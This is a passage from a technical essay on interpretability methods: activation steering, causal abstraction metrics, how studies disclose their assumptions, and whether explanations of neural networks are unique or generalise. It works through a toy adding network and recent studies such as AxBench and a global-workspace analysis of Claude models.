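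Better examples can narrow the choice. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) shows that if a method recovers concepts only up to a linear mixture, each steering vector may change every concept. Separating the concepts requires pairs of examples that differ in only one. The vector for totals of at least 14 was such a mixture. The inputs (1, 2, 3) and (4, 4, 3) have the same z. Subtracting the first input's activations from the second's gives (3, 4, 1, 0), which is the direction of s plus a harmless change to h3.

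### Does steering recreate a natural state?

A steering vector might still work by putting the network into the state it would reach by itself on a suitable prompt. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, tested this with Function Vectors, which average the outputs of selected attention heads over prompts that demonstrate a task. The tasks included English-to-Spanish translation in a Llama model and turning present tense into past tense in a Qwen model. The vector had to restore the task on prompts whose examples had shuffled answers.

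If steering recreates the natural state, patching in the activation from the correctly matched prompt should also restore the task, and so should a steering vector no longer than the natural difference between the two prompts. Neither did. Patching at one layer gave less than 2% of the gain from patching at that layer and all later ones. The vectors that did work were 77 times as long as the median natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. Shih and colleagues chose these two settings because steering worked well in them, so the result shows that steering can work without recreating the natural state, but not how often it does.

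They also give an example of an edit that passes a stricter test. They trained a model to write down the state of a puzzle after each move, then altered its internal representation of one written state without changing the visible text. In two versions of the puzzle, the model applied the next move to the altered state 80% and 91% of the time, compared with about 2% for random edits of the same kind. When they changed the next move, the answer changed to match. Function Vector steering on the first version also produced the target state on 64% of new examples, but at most 13.4% of the vector (measured by squared length) lay in the part of the activation space that held the state. Someone who looked only at the outputs could easily have mistaken the two interventions for the same one.

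### How good is the control?

Steering also needs to be tested as a control method. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared it with prompting and fine-tuning on Gemma 2 models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. They took 500 concepts from published labels of sparse autoencoder features. For each concept, they had a larger language model write 72 responses that included it, and paired these with 72 ordinary responses from the model to be steered.

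Wu and colleagues ran two tests. In concept detection, each method had to distinguish new texts that contained the concept from texts that did not, including some that used the same word in another sense. In steering, the model answered ordinary instructions, and a language model gave each answer three scores of 0, 1 or 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, so a zero on any of them made it zero. Wu and colleagues chose the steering strength for each concept on half of the instructions and scored it on the other half.

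| Method | Detection (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning (LoReFT) | not tested | 0.741 |
| Fine-tuning (LoRA) | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, one direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Dictionary feature, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Dictionary feature, chosen by its detection score | 0.917 | 0.157 |
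| Probe weights | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Vector trained only to steer | 0.912 | 0.026 |

Prompting was clearly the best at steering, and only ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, came close to fine-tuning. Probe weights were nearly the best at detecting a concept but nearly the worst at producing it. Choosing dictionary features by how well they detected the concept raised their detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but didn't improve steering. Evidently, the directions that reveal a concept in a language model are often poor directions for producing it, as with probe B. Steering more strongly didn't make up for a weaker method, because it always made the model worse at following instructions.

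Dictionary features may be better for steering than this ranking suggests. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that poor labels partly explain the low scores. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, relabelled features of the larger Gemma model by matching them to the tags on Stack Exchange posts, kept the 50 best matches per forum, and chose a strength for each. On several forums, these features scored about as well as LoRA had on AxBench. They still scored below prompting, which also scored higher with the simpler labels. The results show what well-chosen features can do for topics that people tag, but they are weaker evidence about the average feature. Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as "controlled" damage to the model.

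### Opposite effects and side effects

In the adding network, a steering vector raises every output by the same amount, but steering is less consistent in language models. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, built vectors from seven types of prompt. All seven had the intended effect on average, but the effect varied widely between inputs and was often reversed. Steering worked better when the differences between positive and negative examples pointed in similar directions, which suggests that some behaviours have no single direction. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes a 2024 study in which a behaviour that was hard to steer in one model tended to be hard to steer in another.

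Steering also changes behaviours that nobody meant to change. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered three open models towards each of 67 behaviours at five strengths. Another model scored the text for all 67, and they fitted a line to each score against strength. Steering towards one behaviour had side effects on about 22 to 33 others, or between a third and a half of them. The median side effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale, compared with about 0.007 for a random direction. *SteeringSafety* (2025) also found side effects. The most consistent was that making a model less likely to refuse requests worsened social behaviours such as sycophancy.

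Steering towards one behaviour often affected a second behaviour, but steering towards the second did not affect the first in the same way. In one Gemma model, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with effects in both directions, 18% to 26% had opposite signs. The similarity between two steering vectors is the same in both directions, so it cannot predict these differences. The best similarity measure explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects.

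Ong and colleagues' table of slopes is a good example of what Geiger and colleagues' recasting can produce. The table works as a small algorithm that takes a steering strength as input and outputs 67 scores, and intervening on it corresponds to steering the model. It can be accurate without including any step of the model's computation.

### When control is enough

For some purposes, steering only needs to change the network's behavior. A company that wants a friendlier chatbot can check whether the replies are friendlier, and it doesn't matter whether the vector moved the model's own variable for friendliness or something like h4. Venkatesh and Kurapath accept this, describing the limitation they found as "representational, not functional".

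The evidence that steering can control a model's output is strongest for properties such as emotion and mood. *From Attribution to Action* (2026) cites a study with 190 human participants in which steering strengthened the intended emotions in a model's text. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) concludes that steering is powerful for regulating mood but unreliable for constraints that involve facts or identity.

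The weaker claim still has to hold under the conditions of use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* warns that a direction found on one task or set of prompts may not work on another. Knowing the mechanism is one way to tell in advance when it will fail, and testing is another. Ong and colleagues trained probes and a map between layers on unsteered text only, and used them to predict whether a major side effect would strengthen or weaken a behaviour. They were right in 68% to 78% of cases. This is useful for deciding which behaviours to check first, but roughly a quarter of the predictions had the wrong direction.

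## What must every study decide, and is it disclosed?

Before Ong and colleagues could score their forecasts of side effects, they had to decide which behaviours to rate, which model would rate them and how large an effect counted as major. Every interpretability experiment requires choices like these. Most of them appear in the formula for graded causal abstraction, which makes them easier to list. The researcher must choose units, variables and value maps for the alignment, a set of interventions for ω, and test inputs, a similarity measure and a statistic for the score. The researcher must also set a pass mark, which the formula does not include.

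| Decision | Adding network, testing S | Where researchers leave it open, and the usual default |
|---|---|---|
| Units of the network | The coordinate 0.6h1 + 0.8h2 | Patching and circuit analysis take the network's own parts: heads, layers or neurons |
| Variables of the algorithm | X, Y, Z, S and O | Patching names no middle variable and a circuit test has only a switch, so the claim is "this part matters" |
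| Value map | 8 on the coordinate means S = 8 | Swaps need no written map. The part's value on a source stands for whatever the algorithm computes there |
| Matched interventions | Put in the source's value | Probing and labelling features need none. Ablation usually puts in zero or a mean |
| Test inputs | All million pairs of base and source | Most methods use a few prompt templates, and attribution graphs use one prompt |
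| Similarity measure | Exactly equal outputs | Most tests compare only outputs, by top answer, probability or logit difference |
| Summary statistic | Share of pairs that match | The mean |
| Pass mark | 100% | Often none. The researcher ranks methods against each other |

Some defaults involve a further choice, such as which prompts to keep. Researchers often keep only the prompts that the network answers correctly, as Mueller and colleagues did in *MIB*. This stops the network's mistakes from counting against the hypothesis, but the score then gives no information about how the network goes wrong.

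### One false hypothesis, three scores

The claim that the neuron h2 is S is false, because h2 = 0.8s + 0.6z also contains z. Let Δs and Δz be the source's s and z minus the base's. Replacing the base's h2 with the source's changes the network's output by 1.4 × (0.8Δs + 0.6Δz), or 1.12Δs + 0.84Δz. The algorithm predicts a change of Δs, so the two changes differ by 0.12Δs + 0.84Δz.

Suppose the researcher also rounds outputs to whole numbers, which seems reasonable for a network that adds digits. A swap then passes whenever the output is off by less than 0.5.

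| Pairs of base and source | h2 as S, rounded | h2 as S, exact | Largest miss for h2 | 0.6h1 + 0.8h2 as S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 12.0% | 1.35% | 9.72 | 100% |
| Same z | 55.2% | 6.7% | 2.16 | 100% |
| Same z, and sums at most 4 apart | 100% | 12.1% | 0.48 | 100% |

The network and the hypothesis are the same in every row. Holding z fixed removes most of the error. Keeping the sums close together limits the remaining error to 0.48, which rounding removes.

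A simple control would not expose the mistake. On the pairs in the last row, an intervention that did nothing would pass only when the two sums were equal, which happens 12% of the time. The false hypothesis passes 100% of the time, so it would seem to beat the control. Researchers often use similar designs, patching between prompts that differ in one small way.

### Do papers state their assumptions?

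Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue that papers should state what has to be true for their evidence to support a causal claim. Economists call such conditions identification assumptions. For example, a study of whether a training scheme raises wages has to say why the people who joined are comparable with those who didn't. Lin and Liu object that interpretability researchers report good scores instead of stating these assumptions.

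They chose ten papers by judgement, not at random, to cover circuit discovery and patching, sparse autoencoders, causal abstraction and probing. One person coded each paper, checking the main text as well as the abstract:

- No paper had a section on identification assumptions. Six discussed them in part and four did not state them.
- No paper had what Lin and Liu count as a falsifiability test. Three had some analysis of how sensitive the result was.
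- Five treated a score as causal support without separating it from the assumptions, and three did so in part. The two that kept them apart were both mainly critiques of methods.

Two people then coded 30 papers. Again, none had a dedicated section on assumptions, and 19 or 26 reported scores instead of stating assumptions, depending on how Lin and Liu settled disagreements. Under the stricter rule, this included all six papers on sparse autoencoders and all three on causal abstraction, but only two of seven on activation patching. Lin and Liu attribute the lower rate for patching to earlier work on how it can mislead.

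The larger audit is weak evidence. The coders saw only titles, abstracts, venues, years and method labels, and an abstract can't show whether a paper has a section on assumptions. They also agreed poorly on how much a paper had disclosed, with a kappa of 0.26 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The remaining evidence is the ten papers, and their coding is also open to challenge. Lin and Liu find no falsifiability test in Wang and colleagues' study of GPT-2's name circuit, and write that it never engaged with the possibility of parallel paths. But the study's completeness test checked for parallel paths, and the circuit could fail it.

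The list of assumptions is more useful than the counts:

| Method | Score usually reported | What must also be true |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | Patching effect | The patched parts cover every causal path, patching wakes no dormant path, and the metric captures the behaviour |
| Sparse autoencoders | Change in behaviour when steering a feature | The features are the model's own units, can't be split further, stand for one concept each, and leave out nothing that matters |
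| Causal abstraction | Interchange intervention accuracy | The match survives intervention, and the search found a real alignment instead of an artefact of training |
| Probing with ablation | Effect of the ablation | The concept sits in a few neurons or a small subspace, the ablation removes all of it, and the behaviour reflects the concept |

The adding network has already broken one of these, when a swap along probe B's direction wrote 2.5 into h4 and activated a dormant path. Lin and Liu's example for sparse autoencoders comes from Leask and colleagues, who found in 2025 that about a third of the features in a larger dictionary were missing from a smaller one trained on the same data. A smaller dictionary might miss some features even if they were the model's own units. But Leask and colleagues also found that features of the larger dictionary broke down into combinations of the smaller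 one's, which is harder to reconcile with units that can't be split.

Lin and Liu ask authors to say in the abstract whether their claim is causal, name the strategy that supports it, list the assumptions in a numbered section, test at least one or say what finding would count against each, and explain how the conclusions change if an assumption fails. They want conferences to add this to their submission checklists. They concede that such sections could become boilerplate, but reply that reviewers should distinguish real assumptions from token ones.

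None of the listed assumptions concerns which inputs the researcher tested. Someone who claimed that h2 is S could follow the list without mentioning that z was the same in every pair. Three other proposals from 2026 address the test more directly.

### Finding where a hypothesis holds

*MIB* and most other studies average over all their test inputs. *Bucketing the Good Apples* instead looks for the inputs on which a hypothesis works. Its method has four steps:

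1. Keep only inputs that the network answers correctly.
2. Find a candidate place for the variable, by distributed alignment search or by patching whole vectors.
3. Take pairs of inputs and swap in both directions. Link two inputs if network and algorithm agree both times, then search for a large group in which at least 98% of the pairs are linked. This group is the bucket of well-explained inputs.
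4. Train a classifier to predict which bucket a new input belongs to, and look at what it relies on.

The clearest demonstration uses a version of GPT-2 small trained to compute "(A and B) or C", where A, B and C are comparisons between tokens. The researchers began with an algorithm whose only variable was the final answer, and found an early place in the network where swapping this variable worked 78% of the time. In the large bucket of inputs, "A and B" was almost always false, so the answer was simply C. The place therefore seemed to represent C rather than the answer. They added "A and B" as a variable, repeated the procedure and found a place for A. They arrived at the formula "(A and B) or C" rather than the equivalent "(A or C) and (B or C)". Knowing the possible formulas in advance helped them.

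The method also worked on a less artificial task, in which Gemma 2 2B reads ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer" and answers who filled a cup. The hypothesis was that the model finds the right statement by its position in the list. Only 24% of pairs were linked. The well-explained inputs were mostly questions about the first three statements or the last one, and the hypothesis failed for the six in between. Earlier researchers had found this pattern by inspecting each position by hand. A classifier given only the position picked out new inputs on which 90% of swaps worked, and one given sparse autoencoder features reached 98%.

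The third result is less informative than its high scores suggest. On *RAVEL*, the researchers looked for a representation of the language spoken in a city in Llama 3.1 8B, using the version of alignment search that also trains to leave other attributes alone. Swaps worked only 14.3% of the time on held-out data. The buckets were English-speaking cities and Spanish-speaking cities, each with a score of about 98%. But if both cities are English-speaking, the algorithm predicts that a swap changes nothing, so an intervention with no effect would pass too. The buckets therefore show that the hypothesis fails between languages, but they are poor evidence that it holds within one.

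For the claim that h2 is S, the largest bucket has 74 of the thousand inputs. One bucket of this size combines z = 4 with sums from 0 to 4, z = 3 with sums from 7 to 11, and z = 2 with sums from 14 to 18. Every rounded swap inside it succeeds. So even a false hypothesis has buckets, and scores inside them are high by construction because the search selects for linked pairs. The important questions are how much of the input space a bucket covers and whether a simple rule, stated beforehand, picks it out.

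### How certain is the score?

Even after choosing which inputs to study, a researcher tests only a sample of them. Checking the running score, stopping when it looks good, or searching for failures also biases an ordinary confidence interval. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) proposes treating every score as an average over declared distributions of inputs and interventions, and reporting bounds that stay valid however often the researcher checks the score. If she samples likely failures more heavily, the method reweights them so that the score still estimates the average over the declared distributions.

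Asiaee first tested simplified versions of a small network that recognises handwritten digits. These versions kept 64, 128 or 256 of the 512 neurons in one layer. Each test picked some of the kept neurons at random, swapped their values in both the full and the simplified network for values from another image, and checked whether the two networks still gave the same answer. The rate of agreement depended heavily on how many neurons were swapped. When each kept neuron had a 10% chance of being swapped, the best version, which kept the 256 neurons that varied most, agreed with the full network 99% of the time, and 64 runs were enough to certify a rate of at least 90%. When the chance was 50%, the same version agreed only 69% of the time, and no version reached 90%.

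The similarity measure also affected the score, but only at higher swap rates. When each neuron had at most a 20% chance of being swapped, three measures gave indistinguishable scores. At 50%, counting matching answers gave 0.67, and comparing the full output probabilities gave 0.58.

On the two-name task in GPT-2 small, Asiaee restored sets of 3 to 13 attention heads and measured how much of the clean behaviour came back. All the sets recovered between 96% and 97% on average. For the 13 heads, the sharper of two bounds needed 357 samples to certify at least 95% recovery, and the simpler bound could not certify it with 2,000. Even a set of three name movers passed, but they come late in the circuit, so the certificate does not show that three heads are enough by themselves. Asiaee also limits each recovery score to between 0 and 1, so h2's patching effect of 101.5% in the adding network would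 be recorded as 100%.

Asiaee states that the method estimates a score but can't establish whether the score measures the right thing. For example, on the pairs with the same z and similar sums, 59 successes in a row are enough to conclude, with 95% confidence, that the score is at least 95%. That conclusion is correct for those pairs, even though the claim about h2 is false.

### Average error and worst error

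Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, tested such metrics on ten systems for which scientists agree on a good high-level description, including a gas, predators and prey, a transformer compiled from a written program, and a simulation of the MOS 6502, a 1970s processor. They wrote each alignment by hand, then broke either the description or the system in ways a good metric should detect.

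One study compared more than thirty metrics for telling valid descriptions from broken ones. Metrics based on matching outputs, shared information or representational similarity did not do this reliably, and metrics from causal abstraction did best. Six further tests used faults that were invisible in ordinary runs or appeared only under particular interventions. Interchange intervention accuracy detected the fault in two of the six. It compares only outputs, and it never disturbs the parts of the system that the alignment leaves out.

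Méloux and colleagues therefore propose the Causal Abstraction Error. It intervenes on several variables at once, compares the resulting values, and sometimes overwrites the parts the description omits with noise, since those parts should not matter. It caught all six faults with the noise and four without it. The test somewhat favoured the new metric, because they also built the benchmark and set its pass marks after seeing how the metrics scored. They also knew the right value map for every system, which nobody knows for a language model.

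Adding noise to the leftovers changes which descriptions count as correct. In the adding network, placing S in the coordinate 0.6h1 + 0.8h2 gives an exact abstraction under Geiger and colleagues' definition, but it would fail this test. One leftover, the coordinate −0.8h1 + 0.6h2, carries z to the output, so noise there changes the total. Giving the algorithm a separate variable for this copy of z solves that problem. Noise on h4 also changes the total, although no input moves h4. This is a fault in the description only if the description should cover states the network never reaches. In one of the six tests, noise similarly pushed a valid system into unreachable states and made it look worse.

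The other choice is how to combine the errors across all interventions. According to Méloux and colleagues, Zennaro and colleagues take the largest error, while other researchers take the average. Méloux and colleagues also take the average, because it is easier to estimate from a sample.

The average error and the largest error can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose a proposed algorithm for the adding network computes S = X + Y correctly, except that it sets S to 0 when both digits are 9. With S in the right coordinate, the algorithm agrees with the network on 99% of pairs, and its average error is 0.18. Its largest error is 18, the biggest that any swap of S could produce. Someone who needs to know that the algorithm is never badly wrong needs the largest error, because the average describes how it does on a typical pair.

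A sample can only give a lower bound on the largest error. If a mistake affects 1% of pairs, a sample of 100 random pairs will not include it about 37% of the time, and a 95% chance of seeing it at least once takes 299 pairs. Méloux and colleagues measured the same effect in compiled transformers that rank the tokens in a sequence. They tested a wrong description that failed only when the first token was the smallest. In a sequence of ℓ tokens, this happens one time in ℓ. The number of interventions needed to detect the failure grew in proportion to ℓ, at about 2.5 per token, and did not otherwise depend on the size of the transformer.

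### A recent study, decision by decision

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) combines most of the methods described so far. Gurnee and colleagues argue that Claude models keep a small set of internal representations that they can report on and reason with, while much of their other processing does not use these representations. Anthropic introduced the study in a post of 6 July, *A global workspace in language models* (2026).

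The study's basic unit is a direction for each token (roughly, a word) in the model's vocabulary, called a J-lens vector. To find it, the researchers measure how a small change to an activation affects the model's output at that position and later ones, and average this effect over a thousand prompts. An activation's J-space component is the closest approximation to it that a few J-lens vectors can give when added together with positive weights.

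Three of the study's experiments fill in the list as follows:

| Decision | Swapping an unspoken step | Injecting a thought | Suppressing the J-space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units | Two J-lens vectors | One J-lens vector | The ten most active J-lens vectors at each token |
| Variables | The unspoken step and the answer | The concept that the model reports | A switch |
| Value map | A high value along a word's direction means that word | The same | None |
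| Intervention | Exchange the values along the two directions, at every token | Add the vector throughout the user's message | Remove the activation's part along each direction |
| Inputs | 50 factual questions with two steps | An introspection prompt, with 100 concepts | Fourteen tasks, and text like the training data |
| Similarity | The new answer becomes the top output | How high the concept ranks in the output | Each task's own score |
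| Statistic | Share of trials | Median | Score relative to the intact model |
| Point of comparison | The same swap outside the J-space | The concept's part outside the J-space | Random directions, and a smaller model |

In the first experiment, one prompt is "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The algorithm finds the animal, then looks up how many legs it has. Replacing "spider" with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across the 50 questions, such swaps produced the predicted answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. An intervention that did nothing would score close to zero, so these scores are stronger evidence than similar scores on *RAVEL* would be.

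This differs slightly from interchange intervention accuracy because no source input supplies the value for "ant". The researchers swap two numbers already in the activation, so the result may be a state that no prompt produces. They also confirmed beforehand that the unspoken step appeared in the lens, which would raise the score if they dropped any prompts as a result.

Gurnee and colleagues tested one of the assumptions on Lin and Liu's list, that the effect does not travel by another path. They built a second representation of each unspoken step without using the lens, and divided it into a part inside the J-space and a part outside. Across 90 questions, swapping the inside part gave the predicted answer 61% of the time, although that part accounted for only 10% to 15% of the variation. Swapping the outside part gave the predicted answer 28% of the time, but only 6% when they held the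 relevant J-space values at their original level, so most of the outside part's effect had been passing through the J-space.

Two decisions changed between experiments. The J-space component was limited to 16 J-lens vectors in one experiment and 25 in another, and the researchers acknowledge that this limit is somewhat arbitrary. The similarity measure also changed. When the model had to name an item it was thinking of, a swap counted as a success if the new item was among the top five outputs, even if it wasn't first. Swaps of whole J-lens vectors worked 88% of the time by that looser standard, so this figure is not comparable to the 70%.

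The choice of variables made the most difference in an experiment on language. The model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French". When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model changed its answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. An algorithm with one variable for the language wrongly predicts a French continuation, so an accurate algorithm needs at least two, one for questions about the language and one for writing in it. The researchers found the same division in all four tasks they tried, over eight passages.

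Some of the averages also combine inputs where the hypothesis clearly holds with inputs where it doesn't. In another experiment, the researchers swapped one country, month, animal or number word for another in 16 kinds of question, such as the capital of a country. The predicted answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. Swaps worked most reliably for countries and poorly for number words, and success depended on how strongly the original word was initially present in the J-space. The researchers suggest that the model may process small numbers outside the workspace, in which case the hypothesized algorithm is wrong for numbers. Alternatively, it may represent them along directions that don't match the J-lens vectors for number words, in which case the chosen units are wrong.

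## What does the framework leave out?

Causal abstraction is a standard for judging a proposed description of a network, so a researcher has to find the description some other way. Gurnee and colleagues, for example, couldn't use it to decide which algorithm or directions to try next for number words.

### Where does the algorithm come from?

The candidate high-level model usually comes from what the researcher already knows about the task. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, call this the normal procedure, though they mention some attempts to automate it. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, write that no systematic method exists for choosing candidates. They could list candidates only because their tasks were tiny. For XOR, which is true when exactly one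 of two inputs is true, they generated every formula up to three levels deep from AND, OR and negation, and found 56, but nobody can write such a list for the ways a language model might continue a story.

The best reply is that a standard of evidence doesn't have to supply hypotheses. Nobody blames a significance test for failing to suggest which drug to try. The framework also helps more than that comparison implies, because its three operations (dropping variables, merging variables and merging values) can turn a detailed description into simpler ones. Geiger and colleagues demonstrate this on bubble sort, which sorts a list by passing through it repeatedly and swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order. Their full causal model has a variable for every comparison, every value carried along and every list entry after each pass. It has infinitely many variables, because the list can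 have any length. They simplify it in three steps:

1. Remove the comparisons and carried values, so that each pass turns one list directly into the next.
2. Merge the entries at each position into one variable that holds the position's whole history.
3. Replace each history with the value it settles on.

On the list (3, 2, 1), the first pass gives (2, 1, 3) and the second gives (1, 2, 3), after which nothing changes. The history of the first position is 2, 1, 1, 1 and so on, which step 3 reduces to 1. The resulting model takes (3, 2, 1) and returns (1, 2, 3).

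Each step is mechanical, but a person has to choose which steps to apply. Someone who wants to know how many passes a list needs, for example, must stop before step 3. Geiger and colleagues also started from a program whose variables already had names. Applied to a trained network, the same operations yield a vast number of simpler models, most of which would group neurons into variables that have no meaning to people.

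### Which of several valid descriptions?

The adding network has at least two exact descriptions, one that adds x and y first and one that adds y and z first. Méloux and colleagues wanted to know how often trained networks have more than one exact description, so they chose networks small enough to check exhaustively. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, then searched for explanations in two ways.

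In the circuit-first search, they tried every subnetwork and kept those that computed XOR perfectly by themselves. They then looked for logic gates that the neurons in each circuit could be computing. They found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 consistent readings each, or 45,543 in total. In the algorithm-first search, they wrote down two algorithms for XOR and looked for placements of each algorithm on sets of neurons that gave an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%. They found 159, with some for each algorithm.

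They repeated the experiment with networks of different sizes and random starting points. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. These medians omit networks for which the search found nothing. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one valid placement, and none had exactly one circuit reading. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 perfect circuits.

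The counts are too low in one respect, because Méloux and colleagues skipped the denser circuits and, in the circuit-first search, any gate spread over several neurons. But the counts may exaggerate how much the explanations disagree. Méloux and colleagues treat the same algorithm in two places as two incompatible explanations, but a network that computes a value in its first hidden layer and passes it to the next may hold that value in both. They grant that their networks differ drastically from language models, but reply that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger networks should show why.

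Méloux and colleagues point out that interchange intervention accuracy implements only part of causal abstraction, and they hope that the full theory will help narrow down the explanations. It would rule out some, such as the earlier claim that the coordinate a stores the pair (X, Y), but it can't guarantee that only one remains, since both orders of addition meet the exact condition. In *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, Lorenz and Tull (2026) propose a stronger condition, under which each mechanism of the algorithm must match a piece of the network, but this doesn't separate the two orders either. After a suitable coordinate change, the coordinate for y + z depends only on y and z, and the output is that coordinate plus a copy of x.

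Simplicity isn't enough to choose between competing explanations either. Méloux and colleagues doubt that an explanation should be rejected for having one more node than its rival, and in their experiments sparsity never narrowed the candidates to one.

A better defence is that causal abstraction was never meant to identify a unique explanation. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which posit different entities but make the same predictions, and Méloux and colleagues cite this as a sign that a single explanation may be too much to ask. Either order of addition is fine for predicting what a swap will do, but the defence fails for a researcher who wants to say which sum the network computes first. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) suggests that her claim should cover the whole class of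 explanations that her experiments can't tell apart.

### Does a pass carry over to new inputs?

The exact condition covers every possible value of the network's input variables. Researchers studying real networks test only a sample of inputs, usually from a few templates, and the algorithm may fail on others. Suppose we change the adding network's idle neuron from h4 = 0 to h4 = ReLU(z − 9). For digits, h4 is still zero, so the coordinate a still scores 100% as S. But on the input (1, 2, 12), h4 is 3 and the network outputs 15 + 6 = 21 instead of 15.

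Joshi and colleagues argue that interpretability results often fail to hold when conditions change. They cite model edits that revert when someone rewords the prompt, steering vectors that lose their calibration on unfamiliar inputs, and probes that fail when the data change. Suppose a researcher alters some activations and the model starts refusing harmful requests. She can conclude that intervening there changes refusal under the conditions she tested, but not that it will work against new kinds of jailbreak (prompts written to get around a model's refusals).

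Joshi and colleagues also compared the wording of 186 claims from 50 papers with what each procedure could establish. In roughly half, a reader could take the wording to mean more than the evidence supported. This result depends on how the annotators mapped verbs such as "encodes" onto kinds of causal claim. It measures how findings are worded, not how many fail on new data, and the researchers attribute the mismatch to the field's young vocabulary rather than unreliable results.

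The most encouraging evidence in the other direction comes from Huang and colleagues, who asked whether a known mechanism helps to predict when a language model will answer correctly on unfamiliar inputs. They tested Llama 3 8B Instruct on five tasks for which earlier work had proposed algorithms. In one, the model must say whether an item's price lies between two bounds. The algorithm checks the price against each bound and requires both checks to succeed. After finding where the model represents variables like the results of these checks on ordinary prompts, they changed details that should not affect the answer, such as replacing the dollar sign with a lira sign.

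Their stronger method, counterfactual simulation, has three steps:

1. Run the model on the new input and record the value of the aligned part.
2. Put that value into several other inputs that the model is known to answer correctly.
3. Count how often the output changes as the algorithm predicts. A high share means that the model's answer to the new input is probably right.

They scored predictions by the chance that a correct answer ranks above an incorrect one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With the changed currency, counterfactual simulation scored 0.856, and the best method based on the model's confidence scored 0.631. On the two-name task in another language, the scores were 0.997 and 0.767. Across ten such changes, the method ranked first in eight and raised the average score by 13.84% over earlier approaches.

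The result is evidence that aligned variables are useful beyond the inputs on which researchers found them. But the method checks whether the algorithm applies to each new input instead of assuming that it carries over, and it works because the algorithm sometimes stops applying. Huang and colleagues also chose tasks whose algorithms other researchers had already verified, and changes that preserved the structure of the task. On ordinary multiple-choice exam questions, where researchers know only a very incomplete algorithm, the model's confidence predicted as well as the method or slightly better.

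The check can also miss errors that arise outside the aligned part. In the modified adding network, suppose we copy S = 3 from the run on (1, 2, 12) into the run on (4, 4, 6). The network returns 9, as the algorithm predicts (3 + 6). Every such swap succeeds, which suggests that the network is right about (1, 2, 12), but it answers 21 instead of 15. The error comes from h4, which the swap doesn't replace.

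Huang and colleagues found that variables with higher interchange intervention accuracy were generally better predictors of whether the model's answer was correct, but this relationship disappeared as the accuracy approached 100%. Some activations in early layers had strong causal effects but predicted correctness poorly, probably because the model computes them whether or not its final answer is right. They suggest using prediction as a second test when two candidate locations do equally well on interchange interventions.

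### Weights, training and read-outs

A network's weights are part of the mechanisms in its causal model, so a claim about weights doesn't correspond to any variable. Geiger and colleagues partly address this with interventions that edit a mechanism instead of fixing a variable's value. For example, doubling all the adding network's output weights corresponds to replacing O = S + Z with O = 2S + 2Z in the high-level model, and the two models still agree.

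Parameter decomposition, which researchers began to develop in 2025, makes a different kind of claim. It splits a network's weights into a sum of parts, chosen so that the network needs only a few of them on any one input. The adding network's output weights can be split like this:

(−0.2, 1.4, 0, 2) = (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0) + (−0.8, 0.6, 0, 0) + (0, 0, 0, 2)

The first part reads s from the hidden layer, and the second reads z. If we delete the first, the network returns z, which matches an algorithm edited to O = Z. Causal abstraction can therefore test the effect of removing a part, but it gives no reason to prefer this split to one that gives each neuron's weight its own part. Deleting the weight on h1 leaves 1.4h2, which equals 1.12s + 0.84z, and an algorithm edited to O = 1.12S + 0.84Z matches that just as exactly. The reason to prefer the first split has to come from parameter decomposition's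 own criterion, that few parts should be needed on each input. When x and y are both 0, the first split needs only the part that reads z, while the second needs the weights on both h1 and h2.

The theory allows any choice of variables, so the weights could be variables too. But interchange interventions on them would change nothing, because a weight has the same value on every input, as h4 does in the original network.

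Training raises a similar difficulty, because two networks can implement the same algorithm but learn differently. Suppose we delete the idle neuron h3 = x − y from the adding network. The smaller network still implements S = X + Y, O = S + Z, which leaves out h3 because the output doesn't depend on it. Now suppose we retrain only the output weights of each network to compute 2x + z. The original network can do this by raising the weight on h3 from 0 to 1, since (x + y + z) + (x − y) = 2x + z. The smaller network can't, because its hidden layer no longer separates x from y.

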